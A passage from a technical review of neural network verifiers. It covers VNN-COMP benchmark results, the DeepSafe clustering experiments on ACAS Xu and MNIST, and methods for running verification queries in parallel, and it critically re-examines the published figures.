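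Property 7 requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The property is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Katz and colleagues had attributed a timeout on this property to the large input domain and the particular network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries.

For the proofs on single networks, the newer times are about 6,000 to 47,000 times shorter. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but the methods also changed greatly.

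Reluplex had itself been a large improvement on general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues compared it with five of them on eight simple satisfiable queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSAT answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi took about a second when it could avoid case splits and otherwise ran out of time. Other queries about these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, took Reluplex minutes or hours and take a current verifier seconds.

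### Results of VNN-COMP

The competition groups its queries into benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the time limit for each query, and the limits are supposed to add up to no more than six hours. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Seven tools made the final ranking, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

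The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The regular track contained 3,373 queries about 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote over two months, came second with 92 percent. PyRAT solved 79 percent. SuperSimple solved 46 percent using only an attack and incomplete bounds, so nearly half the queries didn't need a complete verifier.

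A single benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the queries. They concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them its overall share would be 91 percent. The results for individual benchmarks differ much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |
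| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 600 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 210 s | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| CORA, digits and photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 30 s | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
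| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |

The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 queries. Some of those queries allow only one pixel to change, but others cover all 150,528 pixel values. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The transformers compute products and other nonlinear functions in addition to ReLUs, and the verifier has to bound those too.

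Small regions help explain the result on MetaRoom. Each region covers the views from a camera that moves by a tiny amount, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. But solvers can also handle large regions if the network is small and has few inputs. In the Cersyve benchmark, which concerns safety certificates for control systems, each query covers the entire set of permitted states. The networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 queries.

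Several benchmarks remain hard. α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of the 60 queries on Kaulen's certified networks, and Vibecheck solved 55 percent, with an average time limit of six minutes per query. On a traffic-sign benchmark, where most of the networks' weights are restricted to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for 45 queries, but no tool proved any region safe.

The CORA benchmark shows that a verifier can solve most queries even when proofs are difficult. The benchmark's networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, and their developers trained some normally and others with two methods meant to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN solved 152 of the 180 queries, but 127 of the answers were counterexamples. It proved only 25 of the 53 queries for which it found no counterexample.

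The evidence that queries have become easy is weaker for the vision transformers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. However, the benchmark's designers had already removed almost every image on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose incorrect proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

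### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify is a recent improvement to the search that Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN. Relaxed clipping, one of its two forms, shrinks the input box. The other, complete clipping, narrows the ranges of individual neurons directly, which takes more computation for each subquery. Zhou and colleagues tested both on earlier VNN-COMP benchmarks. In the table, relaxed clipping includes a change of order that splits each box before clipping it.

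| Benchmark | Clipping | Subqueries | Total time for proofs | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s | 138 |
| | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s | 139 |
| | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 139 |
| LSNC, stability of controllers | none | 142 million | 115 s | 40 |
| | relaxed | 66 million | 98 s | 40 |
| | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 40 |
| NN4Sys, networks for databases and video | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 194 |
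| | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 194 |
| | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 194 |

On LSNC, complete clipping removed 96 percent of the subqueries but reduced running time by only 27 percent. On NN4Sys, it halved the number of subqueries but made the proofs 80 percent slower. A smaller search tree saves time only if the work at each node doesn't grow too much, so counts of subqueries or case splits don't reliably indicate running time.

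Complete clipping was most useful on two long queries about the stability of a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN finished neither query within three days. On the first, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subqueries, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. The second query covers a larger region around the aircraft's stable state. Relaxed clipping timed out on it, and complete clipping took 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subqueries.

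The gains were smaller on image classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 with one version of the verifier and from 121 to 131 with a stronger one. At most 168 of the queries could be safe, so the solver may still be failing to prove some true properties. On TinyImageNet, clipping raised the stronger version's proofs from 138 to 144, and at most 157 queries could be safe.

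### Does solving time grow exponentially in practice?

A clean test of how network size affects solver time would use networks that differ only in size, keep the task, region, training and solver the same, and run every query to completion. The published timings fall short of this in different ways.

The Reluplex experiment controls the most factors, but it varies the region's radius, not the network's size. Even with one network and one solver, how proof time grew with the radius depended on the point. At point 2, it grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by 4 to 5 with each 0.025 increase in the radius. At point 5, it grew roughly as the radius to the power 3.4.

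Kaulen's pairs of networks vary in width, but the results are counts of timeouts. A query stopped at 1,000 seconds could have needed slightly more time or vastly more. More timeouts on a wider network are therefore consistent with both polynomial and exponential growth in solver time.

Even networks modeled on a hardness proof can be easy to verify at moderate sizes. For VNN-COMP, Edoardo Manino translated 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, using gadgets inspired by those in the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives up to 700 ReLUs and 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. NP-hardness describes how the worst case grows with size, and random formulas of this size may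 not be close to the worst case.

At the other extreme, the quadrotor queries show that a good solver can still need an enormous search. Those 1.1 billion subqueries are about 2³⁰, the number that 30 levels of splitting would produce if the solver could discard none of them. A few more levels would make such a search infeasible. This is what exponential growth looks like in practice, but these are particular queries, and they don't establish how hard the average query becomes as networks grow.

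Solver time also varies too much among queries of equal size for size alone to predict it. All the ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, yet in 2026 PyRAT's proofs took from less than a second to 25 seconds. Which queries are slow also depends on the solver. On one ACAS Xu query, the verifier nnenum took 77.5 seconds and another verifier, CORA, took 6.6. On a different query, nnenum took 0.8 seconds and CORA took 67.

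König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, also found, on a larger scale, that no single verifier was best on all queries. They tested several verifiers on 38 CIFAR networks and 41 MNIST networks, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. They also reanalysed the 2022 competition and found that nnenum and PeregriNN, two tools with competitive scores on fully connected networks, had each solved many queries that the other had not. Whether a query times out therefore depends on the solver as well as the query, and running several solvers in parallel can answer more queries than running the best one alone.

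The choice of benchmarks limits the conclusions further. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could verify. The 80 and 88.5 percent that α,β-CROWN solved are shares of the remaining images, and its share of all images would be higher. Kaulen selected queries by their earlier running time. For each of his six networks, he took two that had finished within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN had therefore timed out on 30 percent of the benchmark's queries at the longer limit, compared with 5 percent of the full set.

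Other choices in the competition favour the tools. Their developers vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed several of them, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. Developers can also tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance. König and colleagues instead ran the verifiers without tuning, since an ordinary user may not be able to tune them. Such a user could see lower success rates than the competition's winners.

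Year-to-year changes in the totals are just as hard to interpret, because the mix of benchmarks changes. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future editions include benchmarks designed to track progress across years. For now, the ACAS Xu queries are one of the few long series with fixed networks and regions, but current tools solve them too quickly for us to learn much about larger networks from them.

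## The DeepSafe experiments on clusters of labelled data

The timings so far are for regions that researchers specified by hand or drew around single inputs. In DeepSafe, a clustering program picks the regions from labelled data. Gopinath and colleagues first tried this in 2017 on one ACAS Xu network and one MNIST classifier, with Reluplex as the verifier. They proved 18 clusters safe on the ACAS Xu network and none on the MNIST classifier.

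### From data points to clusters

The program uses k-means, a standard algorithm for dividing points into k groups. K-means places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It ignores labels, so a group can contain several of them. DeepSafe therefore applies it repeatedly:

1. The program runs k-means on all the data, with k equal to the number of labels.
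2. It splits every group with mixed labels again, until each group has a single label l.
3. For each group, it computes the average distance r from the points to the centre and uses r as the radius of the ball.
4. It ranks the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n points, and sets aside those with low density.
5. For each remaining cluster, Reluplex answers one query per wrong label.

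As an example, six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The point at 8 has label B and the others have label A. With k = 2, k-means can produce the groups {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}. The group {8, 9, 10} has mixed labels, so the program splits it into {8} and {9, 10}. The points in {0, 1, 2} have an average distance of 2/3 from their centre at 1, which gives a density of 4.5. The group {9, 10} has an average distance of 0.5 and a density of 4, so it ranks second by density. The group {8} has only one point, so its radius is 0.

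The ball around 1 runs from 1/3 to 5/3 and leaves out two of the three points used to compute it. A radius equal to the maximum distance would have included all three. Gopinath and colleagues preferred the average distance because the edges of a k-means cluster tend to lie where data are sparse, and the true label may change there.

They rank the clusters by density for a similar reason. If a cluster is dense and all its points share one label, they consider it unlikely that an input near the centre should have a different label. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, also hypothesise that the network is well trained there.

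But n/r measures points per unit of distance, not per unit of volume, and in five dimensions the difference is large. A cluster of 100 points with r = 0.1 has a density of 1,000, while a cluster of 400 points with r = 0.3 has a density of 1,333. The larger cluster ranks higher, although the smaller one has about 60 times as many points per unit of volume. On an evenly spaced grid, a compact cluster twice as wide as another has about 32 times as many points and scores about 16 times as high. The ranking can therefore put wide clusters first, and these are harder to verify, other things being equal.

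### The assumption about true labels

A verifier can prove that a network gives the same label to a whole ball, but not that the label is right. DeepSafe covers this gap with an assumption. For a cluster with centre c, radius r and label l, every input x satisfies

‖x − c‖ ≤ r ⇒ the true label of x is l.

If every input in the ball should have the cluster's label, any input that the network labels differently is an error. Otherwise, a counterexample may be an input that the network labels correctly, and a proof that the network gives the whole ball the cluster's label can cover inputs that it mislabels. Gopinath and colleagues recognise both problems. They trust the clusters only close to known inputs, and warn that irrelevant attributes can distort the distances even there.

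The shape of a cluster can also make the assumption false. Suppose six points with label A lie along a line, at (−3, 0), (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Their centre is (0, 0), and their average distance from it is 2. A point with label B at (0, 1.5) may belong to a different cluster, centred at (0, 2.5), and still lie inside the ball of radius 2 around (0, 0). Shrinking the radius to the average distance makes such overlaps rarer but does not rule them out.

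Păsăreanu and colleagues compare the clusters to likely invariants in program analysis, which are properties that a tool guesses from observed runs of a program and then tries to prove. The comparison fits the network's behaviour, which Reluplex checks, but not the true labels, which remain a guess after the proof.

### Targeted robustness

For each wrong label l′, Reluplex searches for an input x with

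‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l),

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance and the second inequality is reversed for ACAS Xu. If no such input exists, the region has targeted robustness for l′, and Gopinath and colleagues call it a targeted safe region. If Reluplex rules out every wrong label, the region is completely safe.

A partial guarantee can be useful. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a network that reads traffic lights for a car. Its designers need a proof that it never mistakes a red light for green, but they might tolerate it mistaking a green light for yellow. Using a separate query for each label also means that a proof for one label still holds if the solver runs out of time on the next.

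The query tests a stricter condition than the property itself. Suppose that at some input the right label scores 2, the label l′ scores 3 and a third label scores 5. The query for l′ is satisfiable because l′ scores higher than the right label, but the network chooses the third label. Ties aside, a satisfiable query therefore shows that the region is not completely safe, but it doesn't show that the network ever chooses l′ there.

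Gopinath and colleagues ordered the queries by the scores at the centre, starting with the runner-up. The runner-up is the label most likely to overtake l nearby, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it completes a proof. They also gave Reluplex lower and upper bounds for every input in the cluster, so it could detect ReLUs that never switch there.

### Results on ACAS Xu

The experts who developed the system supplied a list of important values for each of the network's five inputs. The data contained every combination of these values, a grid of 2,662,704 points. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the team labelled the points by running the network itself on the grid and then verified the resulting advisories.

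The labels are the network's own answers, so the network agrees with them at every grid point by construction. Any wrong answer that the team's check missed became the expected label. Reluplex could therefore only test whether the network keeps giving the same advisory between the grid points. Density here depends on how closely the experts spaced their grid values and how far one advisory extends, not on how often aircraft meet in a given way.

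Clustering with Euclidean distance produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point, averaging about 375 points each, and 146 single points. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, allowing 12 hours for each.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof for all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Proof for some wrong labels, timeout for the others | 9 |
| Timeout for all four wrong labels | 3 |
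| Counterexample | 6 |
| No outcome reported | 4 |

The reported outcomes add up to 36 clusters, and Gopinath and colleagues do not explain the other four. The 18 complete proofs cover 45 percent of the clusters they tried, and domain experts confirmed that these regions were safe. On 12 clusters, Reluplex ran out of time for at least one label, so even a region chosen this way could be too hard for Reluplex to verify on a network with 300 ReLUs. Current verifiers would probably finish most of these queries.

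Gopinath and colleagues showed the network's developers the six clusters that contained counterexamples. The developers suggested looking for counterexamples with the same heading and two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly, because such counterexamples were more likely to be real errors. The researchers then used Reluplex to repeat the search on two slices through each cluster, where only the distance and angle to the intruder could vary. One slice fixed the heading and speeds at their values at the cluster's centre, and the other used the combination that occurred most often in the cluster.

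The second slice needed a smaller radius to stay inside the cluster, and Gopinath and colleagues calculated it with the Pythagorean theorem as √(r² − D²), where D is the distance between the two slices. This formula is correct for a round ball, but the first search covered an L1 ball, which narrows faster away from its centre. With r = 0.5 and D = 0.3 along one input, the formula gives 0.4, but the slice of the L1 ball has a radius of only 0.2. The second slice could therefore contain inputs that the first search had not covered.

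For two of the six clusters, Reluplex proved that neither slice contained a counterexample. These clusters are still not safe under the original query, because the first counterexamples lie elsewhere in the ball. For the other four, Reluplex found counterexamples on at least one slice. The experts considered them valid but borderline and of little interest. Some were inputs where the network advised a strong left turn and the cluster's label was strong right, but near the boundary between two advisories, one may be only slightly better than the other.

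### The part of each cluster that Reluplex checked

The ACAS Xu clusters are round balls because the clustering used Euclidean (L2) distance. Reluplex cannot represent a round ball, so Gopinath and colleagues replaced each one with the L1 ball of the same radius r.

To justify this, they state that the L1 distance between two points is never greater than the L2 distance. In fact, it is never smaller. From (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), for instance, the L1 distance is 0.7 and the L2 distance is 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, because it follows from the correct inequality. If the L1 distance from the centre is at most r, the L2 distance is also at most r, so the L1 ball lies inside the cluster and any counterexample in the ball is also a counterexample in the cluster.

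The replacement costs more when the answer is a proof. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof holds only for the part of the cluster that Reluplex checked. In five dimensions that part is small:

- volume of the L1 ball: (2⁵/5!)·r⁵ ≈ 0.27r⁵
- volume of the L2 ball: (8π²/15)·r⁵ ≈ 5.26r⁵

The L1 ball fills about 5 percent of the Euclidean ball, so the proof covers about 5 percent of the volume of each of the 18 clusters that count as safe. The L1 ball reaches the surface of the Euclidean ball where a single input changes, but extends only 45 percent of the way where all five inputs change equally.

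The region that the verifier checks may not even cover the data. Suppose a cluster consists of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each is at an L2 distance of 1.41 from the centre, so r = 1.41. But their L1 distance from the centre is 2, which is greater than r, so the region contains none of them.

An L1 ball with radius √5·r would have contained the Euclidean ball and had about 2.8 times its volume. A proof for this larger region would have covered the entire cluster, but a counterexample could have fallen outside the cluster, where the expected label is less certain. The smaller L1 ball also gives the solver less to prove, so some of the success on ACAS Xu may come from the change of distance rather than from the clustering.

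### Results on MNIST

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues used L1 distance for the clustering as well, citing evidence that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity in high dimensions. The ball that Reluplex checked was therefore the whole cluster. The 60,000 training images produced 4,524 clusters of several images and 3,029 single images, which made up 40 percent of all the groups. The clusters averaged fewer than 13 images, compared with 375 points for ACAS Xu.

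Gopinath and colleagues suggest two possible causes when there are many clusters of only one or a few inputs. There may be too little training data in that part of the input space, in which case the result could guide further training. Or the images may contain so much irrelevant detail that k-means has to keep splitting them into smaller clusters. Clustering the values in a later layer of the network might then work better than clustering the raw pixels.

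Gopinath and colleagues tried the ten densest clusters, again with 12 hours for each, and proved none of them completely safe. For eight clusters, Reluplex found a counterexample for each of the nine wrong labels. For the two densest, it found one for every wrong label except the one with the lowest score at the centre. They do not say whether the two remaining searches ended in proofs or timeouts. They converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. Some showed a 1 that the network labelled as 8, 4 or 3.

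This did not surprise them, since MNIST networks were known to be easy to fool. The size of the balls probably contributed. An L1 ball limits the total change but not how the change is distributed. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 10 is enough to turn ten pixels from black to white, and two people's versions of the same digit easily differ by more than that in total. A ball whose radius is the average distance between such images may be small compared with the whole space of images and still let an attacker change an image substantially.

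Because nearly all the queries ended at a counterexample, the experiment is evidence about the network's weakness and not about the cost of proofs.

### The figures from 2018

The conference version of DeepSafe appeared in October 2018. Its abstract reports "many" safe regions, where the 2017 abstract had "multiple", but gives no counts. Păsăreanu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeepSafe, published a white paper that month with new figures for ACAS Xu.

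| | 2017 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs | 2,662,704 | 2,662,704 |
| Regions proved completely safe | 18 | 125 |
| Regions proved safe for specific labels only | 9 | 52 |
| Clusters tried | 40 | not given |
| Description of the network | 8 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs each | 6 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total |

The number of completely safe regions rose almost sevenfold, to 177. Păsăreanu and colleagues don't report how many clusters they tried, so the success rate is unknown. They also don't give a time limit, so it is unclear whether the increase came from more clusters, longer runs or a change in the method. They give no new counts for MNIST.

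The new total of 300 ReLUs matches the figure given by Katz and colleagues. The 2017 description implied a network eight times as large, which would have made the method seem able to handle much larger networks.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also publish one of the proved regions. Its centre is (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), which gives the scaled values of the distance, angle, heading and two speeds. The network advises "clear of conflict" for every input within an L1 distance of 0.28 of this centre. One value can therefore change by 0.28 if the others stay fixed, or all five can change by 0.056 at once.

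This region is not especially small, with a volume of about 0.00046. The largest boxes in the radius experiment of Katz and colleagues have a radius of 0.1 and a volume of 0.00032. If both teams scaled the inputs the same way, the cluster is about 1.4 times as large as a box that took Reluplex up to four hours to verify. One published region cannot represent all 177, but its size is consistent with the suspicion that ranking by n/r on a grid favours wide clusters.

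### The missing comparison

Gopinath and colleagues (2017) did not test their claim that many ReLUs behave linearly on a small cluster. They did not report how many ReLUs became stable on each cluster or how long each proof took. They also did not run Reluplex on larger input regions for the same network, or on balls of the same size around randomly chosen points.

The 18 proofs therefore have several possible explanations. The balls may have been small enough to make most neurons stable. The densest clusters may lie deep inside the area of one advisory, where the right label has a wide margin over the others. The ACAS Xu network may simply be easy to verify in most places. Only the first is the benefit that Gopinath and colleagues describe, and it comes from the size of the ball. Katz and colleagues had found that proofs took less time with smaller radii around five arbitrary points, without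 any clustering.

Clustering determines the centre, radius and expected label of each ball. To measure its effect on solving time, one could draw balls around random grid points, using the radii of the 40 densest clusters, and run the same solver on the random balls and the cluster balls with the same time limit. If the cluster balls yielded more proofs, the choice of centre would have helped. One would also need to compare the margins at the centres, because a random point is more likely to lie near the boundary between two advisories, where the correct answer is a counterexample.

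How much clustering helps also depends on the alternative. A cluster is small compared with the whole input space, but usually larger than the neighbourhood a user would check around a single data point. Clustering therefore leads to fewer but larger queries than checking around each data point. Irfan, Julian and colleagues used it for this purpose in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*.

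The DeepSafe experiments tested 45 networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Each network has five inputs and 150 ReLUs, and its training data contain more than 810,000 points, too many to check one by one. The program grouped adjacent points that shared a label, then divided each group into boxes that contained no points from other groups, which avoids the overlaps that a ball can create. This produced about 76,000 boxes per network on average, cutting the number of solver calls by a factor of about ten. The labels came from the original lookup table, so a counterexample showed that the network disagreed with the table, not merely that it was inconsistent.

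Irfan and colleagues drew a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1 percent of the total, rather than starting with the densest groups. They checked the boxes with Marabou, a newer verifier than Reluplex. Marabou finished 36,277 of them within 20 minutes on four processor threads, with a median solving time of 3 seconds and a mean of 14. It finished the other 98 with more time or more threads.

When a box contained a counterexample, the program split it and checked the parts in the same way, until each side of a part was down to 5 percent of that input's full range. The result for each box was the share of its volume that Marabou proved safe. The median across the 45 networks was 99.66 percent. The share was above 95 percent for 41 networks and 67.03 percent for the worst. DeepSafe would have recorded any box with a counterexample as unsafe, however small the faulty part.

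Because the sample was random, these percentages are estimates for all the boxes. DeepSafe's 18 proofs out of 40 cover only the top-ranked clusters and cannot be extended to the other 7,060. It is unclear whether clustering explains the short solving times, because the networks have half as many ReLUs as those of ACAS Xu, the solver is newer, and Irfan and colleagues did not time randomly placed boxes for comparison.

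A network's training can matter as much to verification as the choice of region. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) certified DeepSafe's targeted safe regions for ACAS Xu in a single forward pass, which is one ordinary run of the network. They note that earlier formal methods needed hours to verify this property, even on smaller networks.

Their method uses an upper bound K on how fast the difference between two scores can change. Suppose the right label scores 2 more than a wrong one at the centre of a region, and K is 4. Within a distance of 0.28, the difference can shrink by at most 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, so the right label still scores higher and no search is necessary. Within a distance of 0.6, the difference could shrink by up to 2.4, so the network rejects the input, even if the region is safe.

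Leino and Fredrikson compute K by multiplying together a bound for each layer, which is fast but can give a value far above the true one. They therefore include the certification in the training, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is useful. This makes the method poorly suited to networks that are already trained, such as the one Gopinath and colleagues tested. Reluplex took up to 12 hours per cluster on that network, but it didn't require changing the weights.

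## Experiments on running the queries in parallel

Gopinath and colleagues also expected clusters to save time because separate machines can verify them simultaneously. They gave no timings for this, but other researchers have timed parallel runs of Reluplex and later verifiers.

### Three ways to divide the work

A user can divide the work by region, by wrong label, or by splitting a single query into pieces. In DeepSafe's ACAS Xu experiment, 7,100 clusters with four wrong labels each would give 28,400 queries, none of which depends on another's result. A coordinating program only has to hand out the queries, collect the answers, and perhaps stop work on a cluster's other labels once one label yields a counterexample.

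Pieces of a single query are harder to manage because their running times are unpredictable. A verifier creates the pieces by splitting the input box or an unstable neuron, and one half may take a second while the other takes an hour. The program therefore has to keep dividing the slow pieces and sending the parts to idle machines, a process called load balancing.

### Five machines on one ACAS Xu network

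Katz and colleagues tested division by label on their property that every advisory's score stays within ε of its value at the centre. The property fails if any one of the five advisories violates it, so the query can be split into parts that different machines check. They ran 15 queries, covering five points with three values of ε each, first on one machine and then on five. The table shows all three counterexamples and three of the 12 proofs.

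| Query | Answer | One machine | Five machines | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1, ε = 0.03 | proof | 38,161 s | 9,145 s | 4.2 |
| Point 2, ε = 0.01 | proof | 1,272 s | 277 s | 4.6 |
| Point 4, ε = 0.02 | proof | 774 s | 249 s | 3.1 |
| Point 1, ε = 0.02 | counterexample | 7,548 s | 785 s | 9.6 |
| Point 4, ε = 0.01 | counterexample | 17 s | 17 s | 1.0 |
| Point 1, ε = 0.01 | counterexample | 5 s | 5 s | 1.0 |

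All 12 proofs ran between 3.1 and 4.6 times faster on five machines than on one. A proof must rule out a violation for every advisory, so the total work stays the same and the speedup can be at most about five times. The actual speedup was smaller because a run lasts until its slowest part finishes. With one advisory per machine, the slowest part of the longest proof took 9,145 seconds, while the average part took 7,632.

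A speed-up of 9.6 on five machines is possible because a run can stop at the first violation. Katz and colleagues do not explain this result, but the single machine probably spent most of its 7,548 seconds on advisories that had no violation. With five machines, one could start on the violated advisory at once and find the counterexample after 785 seconds. The queries that took 5 and 17 seconds gained nothing, perhaps because the single machine happened to check the violated advisory first. Checking in a good order can therefore provide some of the same benefit without extra machines. Katz and colleagues suggest starting with regions where the network's output changes steeply, since violations are more likely there.

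Their figures also show that dividing the work by region alone can save little time. At ε = 0.03, the proofs for the five points took 40,754 seconds in total on one machine. With one machine per point, the last proof would finish after 38,161 seconds, a saving of 6 percent. If the five machines instead worked on one point at a time, dividing its proof by advisory, they would finish all five points after 9,791 seconds. Even 25 machines, one for each pair of point and advisory, would need 9,145 seconds.

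### Split-and-Conquer

Division by label gives only nine parts for a digit classifier. To use more machines on one hard query, the verifier has to divide the query itself. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe a method for this called Split-and-Conquer, which they added to the verifier Marabou. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the query into as many subqueries as there are processors and puts them in a queue, each with the same time limit.
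2. Each processor takes a subquery from the queue and runs the solver on it.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, the whole run stops. If it proves the subquery safe, the processor takes the next one.
4. If the time runs out, the program divides the subquery into four and adds the parts to the queue, with a limit 1.5 times as long.

When the queue is empty and every processor has finished, the whole region is safe. Wu and colleagues set the first time limit, in seconds, to a tenth of the network's size. If size means the number of ReLUs, an ACAS Xu query starts with 30 seconds. The limit rises to 45 seconds after one division and to about 29 minutes after ten. With short limits at the start, the program quickly finds which subqueries are hard, and the longer limits later keep it from dividing a subquery that only needs a little more time.

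When a subquery times out, the work on it is lost. Wu and colleagues prove that if the region is safe, less than a quarter of the calls to the solver time out. Each timeout adds four calls, so a program that starts with N₀ subqueries and has t timeouts makes N₀ + 4t calls in total. The share of time lost can be higher than a quarter, because a call that times out always uses its full time limit.

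The choice of which neuron to split on also affects the running time. Suppose splitting on one neuron gives halves that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting on another gives halves that take 150 and 160. Both splits create 310 seconds of work, but two processors finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160. Wu and colleagues observed that in many splits, one or both halves take about as long as the original query, so running them in parallel saves little or no time.

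To find balanced splits, they use a measure called polarity. For a neuron whose weighted sum lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the polarity is

p = (l + u)/(u − l).

If the sum lies between −1 and 3, p is 0.5. The inactive half then has a much narrower range than the active half and is probably easier. If the sum lies between −2 and 2, p is 0 and the halves are more likely to be equally hard. The program splits on the neuron with polarity closest to 0 among the first 5 percent of unstable neurons, counted from the input. It chooses from early layers because fixing a neuron there can tighten the bounds of many later ones.

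The program can make use of unbalanced neurons before the search starts. For each unstable neuron, it assumes the state with the narrower range and gives the solver two seconds to prove that no counterexample exists in that state. If the solver succeeds, the neuron must have the other state in any counterexample, so the verifier never has to split on it. These trials are independent and can run in parallel. In a test on 120 queries, they fixed between 14 and 19 percent of the ReLUs on average, depending on the time allowed for each. With limits above eight seconds, the trials took more time than they saved.

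Wu and colleagues compared running 680 queries on one processor core and on eight, with a time limit of one hour per query. The TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image of 128 or 2,048 pixels.

| Benchmark | Queries | One core | Eight cores, splitting inputs | Eight cores, splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
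| MNIST | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |
| All | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 |

With input splitting, eight cores solved fewer queries than one core did without dividing them. Input splitting worked best on ACAS Xu but is poorly suited to images, because halving one pixel's range fixes few neurons. The best combination solved 574 queries. It split inputs on ACAS Xu and neurons on the image networks, tested neurons in advance, and used polarity to decide which half to try first.

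These counts don't show how much faster a given query became, but a separate experiment comes closer to measuring this. Wu and colleagues took five of the hardest ACAS Xu proofs that Split-and-Conquer could finish within two hours on four cores, and ran them on a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers. Each doubling of the number of workers reduced the average time by about the same factor, up to more than a hundred workers. The gains shrank only when whole runs were down to a few minutes. The sample is small, with five proofs on networks with five inputs, and it doesn't show how well neuron splitting scales to hundreds of workers. But it shows that a large group of machines need not be left idle while one of them works on a hard query.

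### Batches on a graphics processor

A graphics processor can perform the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once. This suits bound propagation, which is mostly matrix multiplication, but not the usual methods for solving linear programs. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced most of the linear programs in branch and bound with bound propagation. In each round, the verifier takes several hundred open subqueries, splits each on a neuron and computes bounds for all the halves together.

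The experiments tested the verifier on CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, using one graphics processor and a limit of an hour per query. Additional runs handled one split at a time, to separate the effect of batching from that of better bounds. The verifier is compared with BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves a linear program for each subquery. Queries are graded by difficulty according to how long BaBSR took on them. The times are averages in seconds.

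| Queries | BaBSR | One split at a time | Batches | Gain from batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
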